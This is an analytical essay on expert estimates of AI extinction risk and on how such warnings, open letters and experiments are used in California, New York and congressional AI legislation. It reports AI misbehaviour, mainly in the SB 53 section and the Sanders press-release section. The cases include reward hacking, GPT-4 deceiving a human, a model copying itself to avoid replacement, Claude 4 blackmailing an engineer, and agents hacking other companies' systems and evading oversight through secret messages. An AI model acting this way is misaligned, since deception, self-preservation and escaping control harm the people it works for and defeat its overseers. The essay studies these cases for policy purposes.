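AI researchers had exchanged these probabilities for years, but most of the public heard of them only after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear privately. Coxon gave no probability, and his most striking claim was about other people's beliefs.

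Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and had not resigned, replied that Coxon was correct because "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. That last remark may be more useful to a legislature than the 10% figure, because it concerns the present and a committee can ask to see the plan.

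Coxon's post had over 110 million views when Axios covered the uproar and more than 150 million by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026). The headline of The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) appears to combine Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline. Even if "by 2030" means by the end of that year, a 10% risk works out to about 2.4% a year, more than double the 1.05% implied by Hubinger's decade. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Hubinger considered current risks low and that the 10% was for a future without proper safeguards. His original post did not include that condition. If he meant the 10% to be conditional, his overall estimate could be lower, since safeguards might work.

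Many people treated Hubinger's post as a blunder or as fear marketing by a company weeks from going public. The computer scientist Cal Newport responded more angrily in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Security experts were calmer. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that they argued incidents already on record warrant tighter oversight, not panic. A government lawyer could use those incidents to defend some oversight laws without citing P(doom).

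In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) remarks that in some circles a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme position. That is nearly 7% a year, more than six times the yearly equivalent of the 10% figure that had caused an uproar while he was drafting the essay.

Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. Axios reported that he was calling senators to a briefing the following week on what he called AI's "extraordinary dangers".

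## Near-zero estimates and refusals to give a number

A company attacking an AI law could cite many well-known skeptics, but they don't all disagree with Hinton about the same thing. LeCun thinks the probability of extinction is far lower than Hinton does. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, decline to estimate the probability. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who study the harms of AI systems already in use, mainly object to the attention extinction gets. Only LeCun's view directly contradicts an estimate of 10% or 20%.

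### How low is near zero?

LeCun's best-known figure is less than 0.01%. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* (2024) reported secondhand both this figure and the claim that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe us out. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, repeats the asteroid comparison in its *List of p(doom) values*. In September 2026, Axios quoted LeCun as saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", though he considers any guess a wild one.

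The two comparisons imply very different numbers. If an asteroid big enough to end humanity arrives about once every 100 million years, the chance of one in the next century is one in a million, a hundred times lower than 0.01%. The nuclear comparison allows a much higher number, since someone who gives nuclear holocaust a 5% chance this century could give AI 0.5% and still agree with LeCun. He gave no time frame for any of these remarks, so 0.01% is best read as a rough sign of how confident he is.

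The software engineer Grady Booch went lower in December 2023. He put the risk at about zero and compared it to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move to a corner and suffocate him. Physicists can calculate something close to that. A room of 50 cubic meters holds about 2.6 × 10^26 oxygen molecules, and the chance of finding all of them in one chosen half of the room is

(1/2)^(2.6 × 10^26)

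This number has about 8 × 10^25 zeros after the decimal point. Physicists can calculate it because they know how gas molecules move. Nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI, so Booch's comparison is better read as scorn for the idea than as an estimate of its probability.

Andreessen's figure is 0%. Taken literally, it could never change, because updating on new evidence means multiplying the old probability by a factor that reflects the evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Like most people who say 0%, he probably meant that the risk is too small to bother with.

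A figure of 0.01% is as subjective as one of 20%. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios, so he and LeCun agree on that point. Humanity's record of surviving every technology so far justifies only modest confidence, so it doesn't make a very low number the natural default. Under a rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of a disaster on the next trial after n trials without one is 1/(n + 2). Surviving 100 dangerous technologies would bring the estimate down to about 1%, and reaching 0.01% would take nearly 10,000. The rule is crude because it ignores everything known about how technologies differ, but it shows that LeCun's number has to rest on reasons specific to AI.

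### LeCun's reasons

LeCun denies that intelligence brings a desire to rule. When the BBC asked him in 2023 whether AI would take over the world, he called the idea "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*. People seek power partly because evolution favored ancestors who did. A machine has no such ancestry, so on this view it could be extremely intelligent without any interest in power.

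The usual reply is that an AI could resist control even if power is not a goal in itself, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and said such incidents were "totally preventable". He may well be right about the cause, but if the agents were only following instructions, software can break into another company's systems without any drive to dominate.

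His other main argument is that today's systems are the wrong kind of AI. In September 2023, he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that large language models "have limited abilities to reason" and that even the most powerful AI was "quite far" from human intelligence (*Testimony of Yann LeCun*). He pointed out that a child can easily learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, but AI had not produced a robot that could. In 2024, he said that language models were not as smart as a house cat, according to TechSpot. He does expect general intelligence to arrive by another route, and *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on a 2023 public debate about existential risk, summarizes him as believing that his own line of research could get there. His low estimate therefore doesn't depend on human-level AI being impossible.

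The claim about reasoning has held up poorly, and LeCun has narrowed it. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI only replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, as Park (2026) reported in Korean for iNews24. This exception is large because both fields require long chains of reasoning. AI research also consists largely of mathematics and programming, so AI that is good at them could help build its successors. LeCun answered that AI advances gradually, in many fields, and that no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule over humanity. He still maintains that current systems do not understand the physical world.

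LeCun has not changed his conclusion. He told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and in Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction. Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun* credits him with strong long-term intuitions about AI design but finds that he has repeatedly underestimated what language models would soon be able to do. That record is relevant to anyone relying on his 2023 testimony.

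LeCun also attached a condition to his optimism when he said in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft, provided that proper safety standards are in place. In an earlier post, quoted on an Effective Altruism Forum page by jai, he wrote that almost everyone thinks making superhuman AI safe is "eminently doable", and that the remaining risk will be worth taking, like the risk of driving or flying. Aircraft makers work under strict government regulation, so a state defending an AI safety law could quote the jet comparison in its favor.

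LeCun has suggested that developers will stop themselves. "If you realize it's not safe you just don't build it," he said in 2023, according to TechSpot. Hubinger is a counterexample, since he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and still works for a company that builds AI.

### One in ten million

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who runs the investment firm AI Fund, has given a lower figure than LeCun's. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, which he submitted for a meeting on 6 December 2023, contains the figure and his reasoning. He wrote "I just don't get it" about extinction risk because he could see no plausible path to it. He added that nobody can prove AI won't kill us all, just as he can't prove that Earth's radio signals won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out.

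Ng then estimated the chance of one scenario over the next 100 years by multiplying three probabilities:

- One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 0.1%).
- Other leading AI systems fail to identify it and raise the alarm or stop it (less than 1%).
- The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, for example by getting access to nuclear weapons (less than 1%).

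The product is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000,000. That is a million times lower than Hinton's 10%, although Hinton's figure covers a shorter period. An effort that removed a tenth of the risk would save 80,000 lives on average at LeCun's probability of 0.01%, but only 80 at Ng's.

Ng called his calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, and he asked for a more rigorous study. Because he set out the steps, critics can identify specific errors. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each is conditional on the previous steps having happened. If the leading AI systems share training methods, a flaw that turns one rogue may also be present in the others, and the chance that the others fail to stop it could be far above 1%. Probabilities of 5%, 20% and 20% would give 0.2%, which is 20,000 times Ng's estimate. His figure also covers only one route to extinction,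 so the total risk must be higher.

The first step relied partly on Ng's claim that the AI of 2023 was smart enough to know that people want it to obey the law and avoid harm. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that this knowledge, if the agents had it, was not enough to restrain them.

Ng also explained why many experts could be wrong in the same direction. Citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he argued that people overestimate the likelihood of disasters they can picture vividly and give too much weight to very small probabilities. That is a fair reason to be suspicious of high estimates, but it doesn't establish how much to reduce them.

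### The step from superintelligence to extinction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, also thinks the case for extinction is weakest at Ng's third step. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but he does not believe that machines are trying to take over now or will try anytime soon. Even if a superintelligent machine did want to, he argues, someone would have to explain how it could kill every human, and he has never seen a sophisticated attempt at such an explanation. In his view, the people who predict extinction know almost nothing about how wars work and underestimate humanity.

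People who fear extinction often answer with an analogy to chess. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. The analogy holds if AI becomes that much more capable than humans and if the contest resembles a game in which one side must lose. Both conditions are disputed, and a prediction without a mechanism leaves a court with very little to examine.

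Marcus also accepts that Coxon was in a position to report what colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but he doubts that those colleagues have much expertise about the world beyond their technical work. Coxon's resignation post had not separated the colleagues' beliefs from their expertise, but a judge could do so when deciding what an industry witness is qualified to say.

Marcus's article rejects extinction by 2030 and gives no probability for later dates. Hubinger's 10% covers the decade to 2036, so the two forecasts don't necessarily conflict. Marcus is also no less worried about AI companies than he was. In a 2023 AFP report carried by TerraDaily, he warned that they are "not necessarily interested in the rest of us". By 2026 he was arguing that talk of doom had made them richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more after every warning.

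### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws on the history of earlier technologies and counts even electricity and the internet as normal. It separates invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use the methods) and adoption (people's decisions to use the products), each with its own speed limits. A laboratory may improve a model in months, while hospitals and law firms take years to reorganize around it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's transformative effects to take decades.

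They also expect people to remain in control of AI, even AI far more advanced than today's, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling it. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. To guard against catastrophe, they recommend resilience, meaning a society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan summarizes society's preparedness for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

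Narayanan and Kapoor write that they "have not tried to quantify probabilities" and are describing the median outcome rather than giving a low P(doom). Half of the probability lies on either side of a median, so it reveals almost nothing about the worst tenth of possible futures. Someone could expect AI to turn out like electricity and still put the chance of disaster at 10%. The two have separately argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, an objection that applies to 0.01% as much as to 20%. A company that cited their work as proof of a tiny risk would be misusing it.

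A more serious problem for their argument is that some dangers can arise before AI is widely adopted. Hospitals can delay AI's benefits by adopting it slowly, but that won't stop an agent that escapes from a developer's computers or a criminal using a model that anyone can download.

Their latest work pays more attention to such possibilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization called STABL. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also say they take seriously recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, and want to measure progress toward it to give the world early warning.

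Kapoor and colleagues still reject what they call technological determinism, the view that superintelligence would overcome every social obstacle. They attribute this view to many AI chief executives and to some of the industry's strongest critics. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, and reformers would have to find ways to make testing faster. They also see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers AI agents had produced. This result is useful evidence against an imminent runaway process, but it could change, so the team plans to repeat the tests with better models.

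The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan is more dismissive of the vocabulary. In an October 2026 interview (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" that does real harm once it dominates public debate. He, too, objected to a way of thinking and gave no probability.

### Extinction and present harms

Bender, Gebru and Mitchell argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Some people who have little else in common with them agree. Ng told the Senate that congressional leaders have limited time for AI and that sensational worries could distract them from products that are actually risky. Lazar and colleagues rejected the 2023 statement for a similar reason.

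The argument is strongest when it is about legislators' limited attention. Present harms have identifiable victims and often known remedies, while it is unclear what a law could do about a machine nobody has built. A legislature that spends its session on the machine may never address the present harms. Someone with a P(doom) of 5% or even higher could make this argument, so it is a mistake to assume that everyone who makes it thinks the probability is low.

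*Munk AI debate* replies that by the same logic any problem would distract from any other, as climate change would from obesity. Whether a risk deserves attention depends on its size, and people who make the distraction argument tend to assume, without showing it, that extinction risk is tiny. A risk can also be serious when it is far in the future. If astronomers found a giant meteor on course to hit Earth in 2123, the commentary points out, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. State legislatures have addressed both kinds of harm, with Minnesota's law on fake nude images and California's SB 53 on frontier models, although some useful laws may still have been crowded out.

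Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Researchers coined it in a 1955 funding proposal, as a marketing term in her view, and people now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess or translate text. If she is right, a probability of extinction "from AI" does not describe a well-defined risk. This objection has some force against the 2023 statement, which never defines AI, but less against a statute that defines the models it covers by the computing power used to train them.

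Bender's position had not softened by August 2026, when *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) called it untenable to recognize the harms of these systems while leaving room for their responsible use. A company that quoted Bender against a law on extinction risk would be relying on someone who thinks its products are harmful.

### What skeptics told the Senate

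Several of these skeptics have made their case directly to lawmakers. Ng wrote a statement for the Senate forum "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", part of a series that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer hosted with three colleagues. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists him alongside Bengio and Russell, so senators had opposing experts before them on the same day.

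Martin Casado, a partner in Andreessen's investment firm, told the forum that people who predict the end of humanity often offer "minimal or no data". *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) warns that their alarm could lead to misguided regulation. His complaint about data is largely correct, but his side has no data to support a probability of zero. Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, made on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues from history that new technologies often prompt claims that humanity has acquired a power it cannot control.

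Researchers concerned with AI's effects on society also took part. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) described the work of her institute, Data & Society, as helping to shape futures "grounded in equity and human dignity". Margaret Mitchell testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2024 alongside a former OpenAI employee, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024).

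LeCun's written testimony contains no probability and does not mention extinction. In it, he argues for sharing AI models openly so that many outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses, and he supports the voluntary safety commitments the White House had obtained from AI companies. According to Longterm Wiki, he later opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of large AI models.

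One argument in Ng's statement applies to frontier AI laws even if his probability is wrong. He thinks governments should regulate applications of AI, such as medical devices, not the underlying technology. He wrote that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could go into a dangerous medical device, so it makes sense to regulate the device. He thinks the computing power used to train a model is an equally poor measure of its danger. The analogy is weaker for AI agents, because a motor does nothing until someone builds it into a machine, while a capable model needs only a simple program around it to act on its own.

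Ng still wanted Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work out realistic disaster scenarios and estimate the chance of each. He also called for mandatory transparency from companies that reach large audiences, partly because a company may not know what harm its own product is doing. A state defending a disclosure law could quote him on that point, even though he puts the risk of extinction at one in ten million.

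## How the statement and the numbers enter legislative records

Ng's estimate of one in ten million is part of a Senate record because he submitted it himself, along with his reasoning. Most claims about extinction enter legislative records secondhand, when a committee's staff or a bill's sponsor copies all or part of a sentence that someone published for another purpose and adds a line of introduction. A court looking for the legislature's reasons will find the copy first, so it matters how closely the copy follows the original.

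### The 2023 statement in California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for the hearing on 2 April 2024, quotes the 2023 statement in full and the pause letter at length. It names Bengio, Hinton, Sutskever, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as signers of the statement.

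The staff introduced the statement as a warning about "the existential risk posed by unethical AI development". The statement itself doesn't mention ethics, and some of its signers fear that well-meaning developers will lose control of their systems.

Ten pages later, the staff used the statement to answer Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill. The group had complained that the bill forced developers "to engage in speculative fiction" about threats with "no basis in reality". The staff replied that this contradicted "very clear public proclamations" from industry leaders and leading academics. They quoted the statement again, but only its first 12 words. They also added endorsements of the bill from Hinton, who called the risks "very real", and Bengio, who mentioned risks to democracies and public safety but not extinction.

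This reply shows that serious people share the worry, not that the threats have a basis in reality. Wiener came closer to showing such a basis when he said that safety testing had found "warning signs" in existing models, though no hazardous capabilities yet. A judge would want to see those tests, but the analysis doesn't identify them.

The statement also came from an interested party. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that proposes or promotes it, and one of SB 1047's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sister organization of the center that published the statement. The staff listed the sponsors on the first page but did not mention the connection where they quoted the statement. Judge Bernal gave little weight to a phrase in the AB 2013 record after tracing it to a supporter of that bill, and a company could ask a court to treat the statement the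 same way. The connection is a reason to use the statement with care, but it does not justify ignoring it, because the signers' views are their own regardless of who collected them.

The California legislature had already come closer to endorsing the concern itself in 2018, when it adopted ACR 215, a resolution supporting the Asilomar Principles. AI researchers and other scholars had drawn up these 23 guidelines the year before. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarized one of them as a call to recognize that AI's risks are "potentially catastrophic or existential". Since lawmakers voted for the resolution, it is better evidence of the legislature's view than a quotation chosen by staff. But the principle is that planning should be in proportion to the expected impact of such risks, and it includes no finding about how large they are.

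### A second committee copies the first

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, sending it to the Assembly, where the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. The analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), opens with three paragraphs from the "Right to Warn" letter by AI company employees. The letter lists risks ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". On the next page, the staff described the amended bill as a strong framework for oversight in the face of the last of these risks, keeping the word "potentially" but not mentioning the other risks.

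The staff also dated the letter two days early and attributed it to current and former OpenAI employees, although two of its 13 signers came from elsewhere. These are small mistakes, but a court that found them might wonder how carefully the staff had read it.

For the pause letter and the 2023 statement, the Assembly staff reproduced the Senate committee's passage, with credit. Two committees therefore cite the statement in the record, but only one did the research, so a lawyer who presented their analyses as independent support would be counting the same work twice.

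The industry groups quoted in the Assembly analysis objected to the bill's cost, vagueness and legal liability. None of them disputed the probability of extinction in the quoted passages, and the analysis cites no skeptic such as LeCun or Ng alongside the statement. The staff themselves, however, thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause one of the harms the bill listed, and they acknowledged that models above the bill's computing threshold might be completely harmless.

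Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener, rather than Chamber of Progress, that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted any solution to be "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which a list of distinguished signers could not provide.

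### SB 53 pairs the statement with experiments

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report of a working group that Newsom convened after the veto. The bill became law in 2025 and requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The Assembly privacy committee analyzed it twice, and the two analyses show how the justification had changed.

The first, *CalCompute* (2025), is dated 16 July. Its opening page reports the objection that the evidence is too limited to justify regulation. *CalCompute* responds by citing the International AI Safety Report, a scientific survey led by Bengio. That report warns that early action might prove unnecessary, but that waiting could leave society unprepared. The committee's staff also distinguished harms that have already occurred, such as deepfakes, from "less-established" ones, including loss of human control over AI.

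To support the concern about loss of control, the staff described several tests:

- An AI system learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and crashing instead of finishing the race.
- GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots off a website, and claimed to be visually impaired when asked if it was a robot.
- A model due for replacement copied its code onto the computer intended for its successor.
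- Models losing at chess sometimes tried to hack their opponent.
- Anthropic's Claude 4, told that it would be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, turned to blackmail.

The staff pointed out that all this happened in research settings and that experts disagree considerably about the danger from rogue AI, partly because there is little evidence. They cited the 2023 statement only after that. This works much better than how the SB 1047 analyses used the statement, because readers see some evidence and the disagreement first and can treat the signatures as a sign of how many people are concerned. The tests don't show how likely extinction is, but a judge can examine how each was done.

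The quotation became less accurate in the July analysis, which ends it after "a global priority" and omits the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. A closing period makes the shortened version look like the whole sentence. Schneier said he had that comparison in mind when he signed. The staff also dated the statement 2024 instead of 2023 and wrote that loss of control was one of the concerns behind it. Many signers did have that concern, but the statement includes no explanation of how AI could cause extinction.

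For a hearing on 11 September, the staff revised their work in *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), changing their July wording that Claude "blackmailed the engineer" to say that it "indicated an intent to blackmail" him. They left the shortened statement and its wrong date, three sentences later, unchanged.

### From extinction to 50 people

SB 53 sets a threshold much lower than extinction. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

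In July the threshold had been 100 people. Lowering it broadened the definition, but most other changes that summer narrowed the bill. Lawmakers removed mandatory audits, limited the strictest duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to the September analysis, they narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns.

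The findings in SB 53 refer to catastrophic risks from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. New York used similar language in the 2026 amendments that rewrote its own frontier AI law. As amended, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* finds that "there is concern" that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. The next three findings cover disclosure, incident reporting and due care. None of the four mentions extinction or gives a probability. The amendments define catastrophic risk with the same figures as SB 53.

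The 2023 statement is good evidence for a finding that "there is concern." A state could prove that finding without showing that the concern is correct, but if a court required proof of a real harm, the state would need more evidence.

The lower threshold also makes the danger easier to establish. Any event that killed everyone by a route the definition covers would also kill more than 50 people, so

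P(extinction by a covered route) ≤ P(catastrophe as defined)

Someone could accept LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% for extinction and still think there is a 20% chance that an AI system acting on its own will cause $1 billion of damage through a cyberattack. Legislators who disagree about extinction can therefore vote for the same law, so the Senate's 37–0 vote for an earlier version of SB 53 is not evidence of any senator's P(doom).

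The table compares what five bills cover and the harm they define. The figures for SB 1047 come from the June 2024 version.

| Bill | What it covers | Harm it defines | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Mass casualties from weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes by AI; $500 million in damage from the last two; comparable harms | Vetoed, 2024 |
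| SB 53, California | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Law |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2026 amendments | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as SB 53 | Law |
| Data Center Moratorium Act, Congress | New and upgraded AI data centers | No threshold | Not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Congress | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | No threshold | Not passed |

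SB 1047 and the law California later passed were both aimed at disasters far short of extinction. SB 1047's operative text already used defined harms, even though its committee analyses quoted warnings of extinction. The biggest change was in the supporting material, which by 2025 included experiments and an acknowledgment that experts disagree.

### Senate hearings in 2023

Lawmakers in Washington were quoting warnings about extinction before the 2023 statement. When Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, its chair, Richard Blumenthal, accurately quoted a line from 2015 in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to "the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, although the line was about extinction.

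Altman's written testimony was about precautions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee later quoted his view that it was "vital" for AI companies to follow safety requirements, including testing before release, and his statement that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4. This testimony is more useful to a state defending a testing requirement than a probability would have been, because it shows that a leading developer considered testing both necessary and feasible.

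On 25 July, the same subcommittee heard Amodei, Bengio and Russell. Amodei warned that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He specified an event and a deadline, so senators could later check whether the warning had come true.

Schumer's forum in December 2023 met in private. Participants' written statements, including Ng's, are public, but estimates they gave only aloud are of little use to a court.

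### Hinton's estimate becomes a proposed finding

The clearest case of a P(doom) in a bill is in the 24 March 2026 draft of Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill would stop construction of AI data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its profits and protect communities from higher electricity bills. Its findings quote Hinton as believing there is a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will "wipe us out".

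This quotation includes the event but omits the deadline. In December 2024, Hinton gave the same range for the next 30 years, and on other occasions he has used 20 years. A reader of the draft can't tell whether the risk falls mostly within the next few years, when a moratorium might help, or decades later.

The draft also omits Hinton's remark that such numbers are wild guesses and his own impression of more than 50%. This makes his estimate look more precise than he thinks it is and hides that he is personally more worried. Hinton stated no conditions, but Bengio's 20% assumes no new regulation, and Irving's 50% applies only if someone builds superintelligence. Omitting those conditions would have distorted Bengio's estimate more than Hinton's was, and Irving's the most.

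Sanders's staff did keep the conditions on some statements. The same findings record that Hassabis would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and that Amodei would favor trying to slow down if other countries did. Without those conditions, the two men would appear to favor pausing or slowing down on their own.

Hinton is one of ten people on the draft's first list of warnings, and most of the others are quoted about something else. Musk and Bill Gates predict that people will no longer be needed for most work, and Larry Ellison describes constant surveillance. The entry for Mark Zuckerberg gives the size and electricity use of a data center his company is building and contains no warning. The findings quote the pause letter and the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence but not the 2023 statement. They cite nobody who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible.

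Even if Congress enacts the finding, its value is limited because Congress would be finding only that experts "have warned about catastrophic consequences" and that Hinton stated a belief. Both statements would be true even if the chance of extinction were one in ten million. To adopt Hinton's estimate, Congress would have to find that AI poses a 10% to 20% risk of extinction, or at least a substantial one, and explain why it believed him over LeCun and Ng.

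### The same warnings in speeches

Sanders has also described the danger in several Senate speeches, with different wording each time. On 25 February, a month before the draft, he said that "some very knowledgeable people" fear superintelligent AI could threaten the human race (Congressional Record, 2026). He said Hinton and other experts had told him there was "a real chance" of humans losing control to AI, but he gave no number. Losing control also differs from extinction, since people might survive it.

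In the same speech, Sanders took Hassabis's prediction that the AI revolution would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster, multiplied the two figures, and announced "100 times the impact". Size and speed can't be multiplied this way, because a faster change doesn't necessarily end up larger. The moratorium draft repeats Hassabis's prediction but leaves out the multiplication.

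By 22 June, the claim had widened from "very knowledgeable people" to all experts. In the Congressional Record (2026) for that day, Sanders asks why Congress had passed no significant AI law when "all of the experts" say that AI is an existential threat. Ng's statement, which senators already had, shows that some experts disagree. A few minutes later, Sanders accurately attributed the fear of AI escaping human control to Hinton and "many other experts".

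Sanders planned a Senate briefing for September, and Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* (2026) listed Hinton as a scheduled speaker. A briefing is less useful to a court than a hearing because it normally involves no oath and leaves no official transcript. To get Hinton's reasons, deadline and doubts on the record, a committee would have to call him as a witness, preferably alongside a skeptic.

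In early December, Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, described the speech as part of a political strategy centered on human survival. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, pointed out that only a president can make such a declaration with legal effect.

Sanders was more careful about experts in this speech. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, quotes him conceding that the fears of "some of the leading experts" might be misplaced and saying that he would "rather be safe than sorry". That argument doesn't depend on Hinton's range, but Sanders would still need some idea of how much risk a pause in advanced AI development removes, because the pause could have large downsides.

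He also compared AI to a toy that had killed children and a restaurant whose food had made customers sick. In both examples the harm has already happened and investigators can find the cause, whereas extinction is a prediction. The comparison is therefore weak on the point a court would examine most closely.

### Incidents instead of probabilities

Sanders used stronger evidence for his most ambitious bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from his office dated 3 September 2026, cites specific incidents and contains no P(doom). According to the release, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. It also says the public learned in July that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages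 and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

The press release also cites the companies' own promises as a standard for their conduct. Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop development if they could not make their systems safe, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. A committee can request the logs of an incident, question the engineers involved, and compare a promise with what the company did next, but it has no comparable way to check a personal probability such as "10 to 20 percent".

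These incidents show that developers can lose control of AI agents, but not that losing control would lead to extinction. The bill's main remedy is a permanent ban, and Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for violators. A law that severe needs an argument about what superintelligence would do, not only about what today's agents have done. Of the published estimates, Irving's would fit best, because it is conditional on exactly what the bill would forbid.

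### Why the numbers have stayed out of enacted laws

Hinton's range appears in the findings of a bill that Congress has not passed. None of the four California analyses quotes a P(doom) when discussing AI's dangers. They rely on the 2023 statement, open letters and, by 2025, experiments. The two enacted state laws define a harm in terms of deaths, injuries and dollars.

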